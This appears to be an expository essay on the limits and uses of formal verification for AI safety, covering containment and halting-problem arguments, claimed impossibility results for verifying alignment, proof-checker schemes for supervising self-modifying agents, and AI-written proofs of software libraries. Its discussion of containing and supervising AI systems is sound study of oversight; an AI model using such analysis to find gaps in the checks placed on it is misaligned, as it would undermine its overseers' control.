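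No single proof system can prove every safe program safe. Let F be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and consider a program that searches all possible proofs in F and outputs "launch" if it finds a contradiction. This program is safe if F is consistent. By a theorem of Gödel, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so F can't prove the program safe. A stronger system can, but there is another safe program that it can't prove safe.

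### Containment and systems that always halt

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this argument to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. They imagined an algorithm that predicts whether a program will harm people and blocks it if so. Their proof uses a program that runs M on w and then harms people. It reaches the harmful step only if M halts on w, so predicting the harm requires solving the halting problem. Therefore, no algorithm can both block every harmful program and let every harmless one run. However, an algorithm that blocks every program it can't prove harmless doesn't need to solve the halting problem, and it may still let enough programs run to be useful.

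Melo and colleagues replied in 2025 that developers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can build a system from operations they have already proved safe and design it so that it always halts. Both ideas help, but each needs a further condition.

Proofs about individual components don't automatically combine into a proof about the whole system. Suppose a component doubles its input, and its specification is that inputs up to 5 give outputs up to 10. Two of these components in a row turn 5 into 20, although each meets its specification, because the second receives 10, which its specification doesn't cover. The proofs combine only if each component's outputs are guaranteed to meet the input conditions in the next component's specification.

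Verification can be undecidable even for programs that always halt, if the number of possible inputs is unlimited. Consider a program that reads a whole number n, runs a fixed program M on a fixed input w for n steps, and outputs "launch" if M has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it outputs "launch" for some n exactly when M halts on w, so deciding whether it ever outputs "launch" means solving the halting problem. If the number of inputs and the running time are both limited, a verifier can check every case, although this may take far too long.

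### Three impossibility arguments

Several recent papers conclude that nobody can verify that a general AI system is *aligned*, meaning that it behaves as people intend. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, gives each system an alignment score between 0 and 1 and calls it aligned if the score is high enough. The paper's "semantic barrier" to verification is that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard and that Rice's theorem applies to systems that can perform any computation. Its "statistical barrier" is that no finite number of tests can establish a property of infinitely many inputs.

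Agarwal illustrates both barriers with a classifier with a single parameter θ. It reads a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between the two values. A tester who tries no input there can't tell them apart, although only the first is aligned. In general, n tests leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, a sound tester must reject all the aligned systems with θ in the lower half.

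Agarwal concludes that a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches the same trilemma in another way. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's and Gödel's theorems to systems with unlimited inputs, then considers the objection that real computers are finite.

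Here Gumbau Mezquita uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly the formulas that hold in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a graph. The proof uses a formula that holds only in structures that record a given machine's run until it halts, so its negation holds in every finite structure exactly when the machine never halts.

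The paper also proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a self-modifying system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita therefore concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing. The paper argues that using a second AI system as a supervisor would not help, because it would have to be equally general and would need a supervisor of its own.

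Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that society will tolerate fewer errors from more capable systems because they can do more damage. But verification becomes coNP-complete once a system's expressiveness passes a threshold, and safe systems are extremely rare among all possible ones. Yao concludes that developers must limit what their systems can do, accept risks they can't rule out, or find approaches to safety that don't depend on verification.

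### What the arguments assume

Some of these conclusions hold unconditionally, while others depend on an unproved assumption or apply only to a verifier that can't read the system's code or weights.

| Claim | Unproved assumption | Holds if the verifier reads the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal: no sound, complete and tractable verifier for ReLU networks | P ≠ NP | Yes |
| Agarwal: none for systems that can perform any computation | None | Yes |
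| Agarwal: finitely many tests can't establish alignment | None | No |
| Gumbau Mezquita: verifying one finite system is intractable | P ≠ PSPACE | Yes |
| Gumbau Mezquita: verifying all finite systems together is undecidable | None | Yes |
| Gumbau Mezquita: safety after self-modification is undecidable | None | Yes |
| Yao: no polynomial-time verifier above the threshold | P ≠ NP | Yes |
| Yao: verification takes exponential time | Stronger than P ≠ NP | Yes |

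ETH would have supplied the stronger assumption in the last row until its refutation in October.

Agarwal's statistical barrier applies only to testing, as when outside auditors can query a model but can't see its weights. Its proof assumes that if two systems give the same outputs on every tested input, the verifier must give them the same verdict. A verifier that also reads the parameter can compare θ with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast. Similarly, the two-case argument for the network that computes the larger of two numbers covers infinitely many inputs without any tests. If P = NP, a polynomial-time verifier could settle every linear specification of a ReLU network by analyzing its weights, so Agarwal's claim that the barrier would remain even then holds only for testing.

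The first barrier is also narrower than Agarwal suggests. Rice's theorem covers every nontrivial behavioral property of programs, but no comparable theorem holds for ReLU networks. For example, "the output is positive when all inputs are zero" is a nontrivial property, and a verifier can check it by running the network once. Agarwal also cites the enormous number of regions on which a deep network is linear, but a verifier doesn't have to check each one. For an input-convex network, it can find the lowest output in polynomial time, however many regions there are.

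Agarwal's definition of completeness also combines two requirements, that the verifier accepts every aligned system and that its certificate covers all possible inputs. The trilemma fails if the second requirement, which could be called generality, replaces completeness, because only the first rules out a verifier that rejects every system. Such a verifier is sound and fast, and it is fully general because it never issues a certificate that could leave out an input.

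Agarwal mixes up the two requirements in the examples. Agarwal classifies tools that prove a property for a limited region as incomplete because they don't cover the remaining inputs. But limiting the region changes the specification, and a tool such as α,β-CROWN can be complete for the new one if it has enough time. Agarwal classifies scores from training on human feedback as complete because every system that reaches the required score passes. This shows only completeness relative to the score, whereas Agarwal judges soundness relative to alignment. The score may not be complete by that standard, because an aligned system could still score badly.

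Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, whose output should be at least 0.5 throughout a square. Interval bounds proved this for 49% of the square, but for the whole square they gave a lower bound of only 0.0002. Agarwal attributes this failure to the statistical barrier. However, interval bounds cover all inputs in a region at once, and they fail because they are loose. The 32 neurons divide the plane into at most 529 regions, so an exact verifier could determine whether the property holds by solving at most 529 small linear programs. The property may even be false, since the network classified only 95% of grid points correctly.

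The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the trilemma. Agarwal recommends that anyone who makes a safety claim specify what it covers and leaves out. For example, OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content describes results on an internal set of prompts and gives no bound for other prompts.

### Finite systems, changing systems and rare ones

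Deployed language models have a fixed context window and limited numerical precision, and Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't make verifying them undecidable either, because it concerns finite structures of every size, as do the undecidable specifications for graph classifiers. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can in principle decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but argues that a general system needs a guarantee for every configuration it might later turn itself into.

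The paper also contrasts general systems with narrow AI, for which it considers tractable certification possible because real arithmetic is decidable. This inference fails because decidable problems need not be tractable. Even verifying ReLU networks against linear specifications is decidable but coNP-complete.

The theorem about self-modification has the same limits as Rice's theorem. It rules out an algorithm that is correct for all systems and all ways of changing them, but developers can restrict the changes. For example, they can let an agent rewrite everything except a small proof checker. The agent may install a new version only after the checker has accepted a proof that the new version meets the specification and keeps the checker in place. If the first version is safe, so is every later one, even if the agent's behavior keeps changing forever. The agent will miss safe improvements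 for which it finds no proof. Gumbau Mezquita mentions proof-carrying code, which similarly attaches a proof to each program, and regards it as a sacrifice, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than never changing the system's behavior again.

The checker also weakens the argument about supervisors. Rice's theorem applies to a supervisor that must decide by itself whether any given system is safe. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be a short, simple program, because the supervised system has to find the proof.

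Yao's claims about how rare safe functions are depend heavily on the specification. There are 2^(2ᵐ) functions from m yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output, and Yao claims that at most one in 2^(2ᵐ) is safe. With three inputs, this allows only one safe function out of 256. That fits a specification that fixes the right answer for every input. If the specification fixes the answer for only one of the eight possible inputs, half of all functions are safe.

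Yao also concludes that, for neural networks, the safe settings of the weights have zero volume in the space of all settings. That can't be true of specifications that a network meets with some margin. If a ReLU network's output must stay below 1 on a bounded region and its maximum there is 0.5, then every sufficiently small change to the weights leaves it safe, so the safe settings have positive volume. Rarity among all possible systems also matters little unless developers choose systems at random. Programs that multiply correctly are extremely rare among all programs, but developers can still write them.

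About 4.6 million random test inputs without an error are enough to establish, with 99% confidence, that a system of any size makes less than one error in a million. According to Yao, even checking for this error rate could take longer than the age of the universe. An exact answer may indeed be very hard to compute, as the results on counting violations suggest, but random testing doesn't require one. The test inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and the result doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the rare failures.

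### Searching for a proof

A decision procedure must return the right answer for every system in its class. In proof search, a person or program looks for a proof by any method, and a separate checker accepts or rejects the result. The search is allowed to fail and leave the question open, so it can be used even when the problem is undecidable.

Suppose a loop fills a memory area of n cells, starting with i = 0. As long as i < n, it writes to cell i and then increases i by one. The proof that it never writes outside the area can use the statement "i is always between 0 and n", which holds at the start and is preserved by every pass through the loop. Because the loop writes only when i < n, every write is inside the area. Such a statement is called an *invariant*, and it serves the same purpose as a barrier certificate for a controller. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every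 safe program, but checking a proposed one with a detailed proof is mechanical. A language model can therefore be used to guess invariants, since a wrong guess only wastes time.

In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and the verification company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work. Two of the researchers, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, had also worked on the compact proofs for small transformers.

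A fuzz test passes generated data to a library and checks for crashes. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications by replacing the generated inputs with all inputs up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that the program exits normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). Claude proved this for 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries.

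The proofs concern compiled machine code for RISC-V processors, so their users don't have to trust the compiler. Rocq, a separate program, checked them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each entry point. No person could read them all, but nobody has to if the specification is right and Rocq works correctly.

Some libraries did not have the property at first. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which ordinary tests had missed for years. One bug let a counter fall below zero during decompression, which could cause the program to write outside its memory area. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. The researchers also found a vulnerability in the widely used libexpat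 library. Claude corrected bugs itself and then proved the property for the corrected code.

Anthropic stresses that the libraries may still have other bugs. The proofs cover only the stated property, inputs and assumptions. For example, an image decoder that never crashed would satisfy the property even if it always returned the wrong picture. The proofs also apply only to programs that run as a single thread and include all the library code they need. They rely on a mathematical model of the processor and Linux, and that model could be wrong.

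Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports another project, in which Google DeepMind engineers and AI agents verified the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, again in compiled form. The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines in the proof language Lean about the protocol's mathematics, and 5.3 million more to show that the machine code implements it correctly. They referred one percent of the code to people for review. Earlier projects of this kind took experts many years.

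Errors can still occur in parts of a system that a proof does not cover. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes tests of a verified Lean version of the compression library zlib. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that runs Lean programs.

These projects verified ordinary software, and their method doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. Programmers write each function and loop for a purpose, which suggests invariants to prove, but a trained network's weights come with no such structure. For the small transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the shortest proofs gave weak guarantees. One could prove that the program running a language model never crashes, but the proof would not cover what the model writes.

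### Who writes the specification

Proof search also depends on someone stating what the software should do. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that AI can verify an application only once a formal specification exists, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong when people use the software. The two projects had good starting points for a specification, because nearly everyone agrees that software shouldn't crash, and Signal's encryption follows a precisely defined protocol.

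Another Anthropic study suggests that the specification strongly affects how many bugs a model finds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes tests on 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of a rule that the software should follow but that is often only implicit in the code. In one method, Claude Mythos 5 tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct. It found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied it. In a simpler method, the model reviewed the code and tested its suspicions, finding 11 bugs without the supplied rule and 20 with it.

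The rules in this study covered data formats and databases. A specification for a general AI system might have to define harm to people. Yao argues that such definitions keep changing as systems gain new abilities, and that different groups can have conflicting but equally valid ideas of safety.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that advanced AI should control important systems only if it comes with a proof of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can also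 be a limit on the probability of harm.

In this approach, the AI can submit a plan or a program along with a proof, and users run only what the checker accepts. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because nobody has to decide the safety of arbitrary systems. The approach does not necessarily require analyzing the AI's weights either.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the difficulty lies in the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is very hard to get. Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates have mostly dismissed these limits, since engineers have known about them for decades.

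The earlier example of a braking car illustrates the objection. At 20 meters per second, a car that brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. On ice it might manage only 2 meters per second squared and need 100 meters. The proof of safety is still valid, but the car no longer behaves as the model assumes. If the model allowed for ice, the controller would have to keep 100 meters away even on a dry road. So a world model need not be complete, but one broad enough to be reliable may allow the system to do very little.

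In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that for proposals that would require predicting effects on the human body, it may be impossible even to write down a useful cautious model. Much of human biology is unknown, including the function of a large share of RNA, and a full model would also need quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds compares requiring such a model to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

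Omohundro replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems to be verifiable, and therefore don't need a method for verifying software in general. Omohundro also expected AI to prove theorems at a human PhD level by 2026, and thought this would make many safety applications possible. Another participant, who strongly supports proof-carrying code, still found the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

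The prediction about theorem proving came true. Metz reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI system took less than a week to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The proofs for the 123 libraries and for Signal also support Omohundro's view that AI can make verification practical where it used to be too expensive. They don't resolve Dickson's objection, however, because the human body, unlike a processor, doesn't follow a published set of rules. The proposals look most promising for software, cryptography and perhaps simple machines, and least promising against harms that depend on biology or human behavior.

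Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of general AI systems. One reason is that even if some developers limit themselves to tools whose safety they can prove, competitors may still build general systems that can do more.
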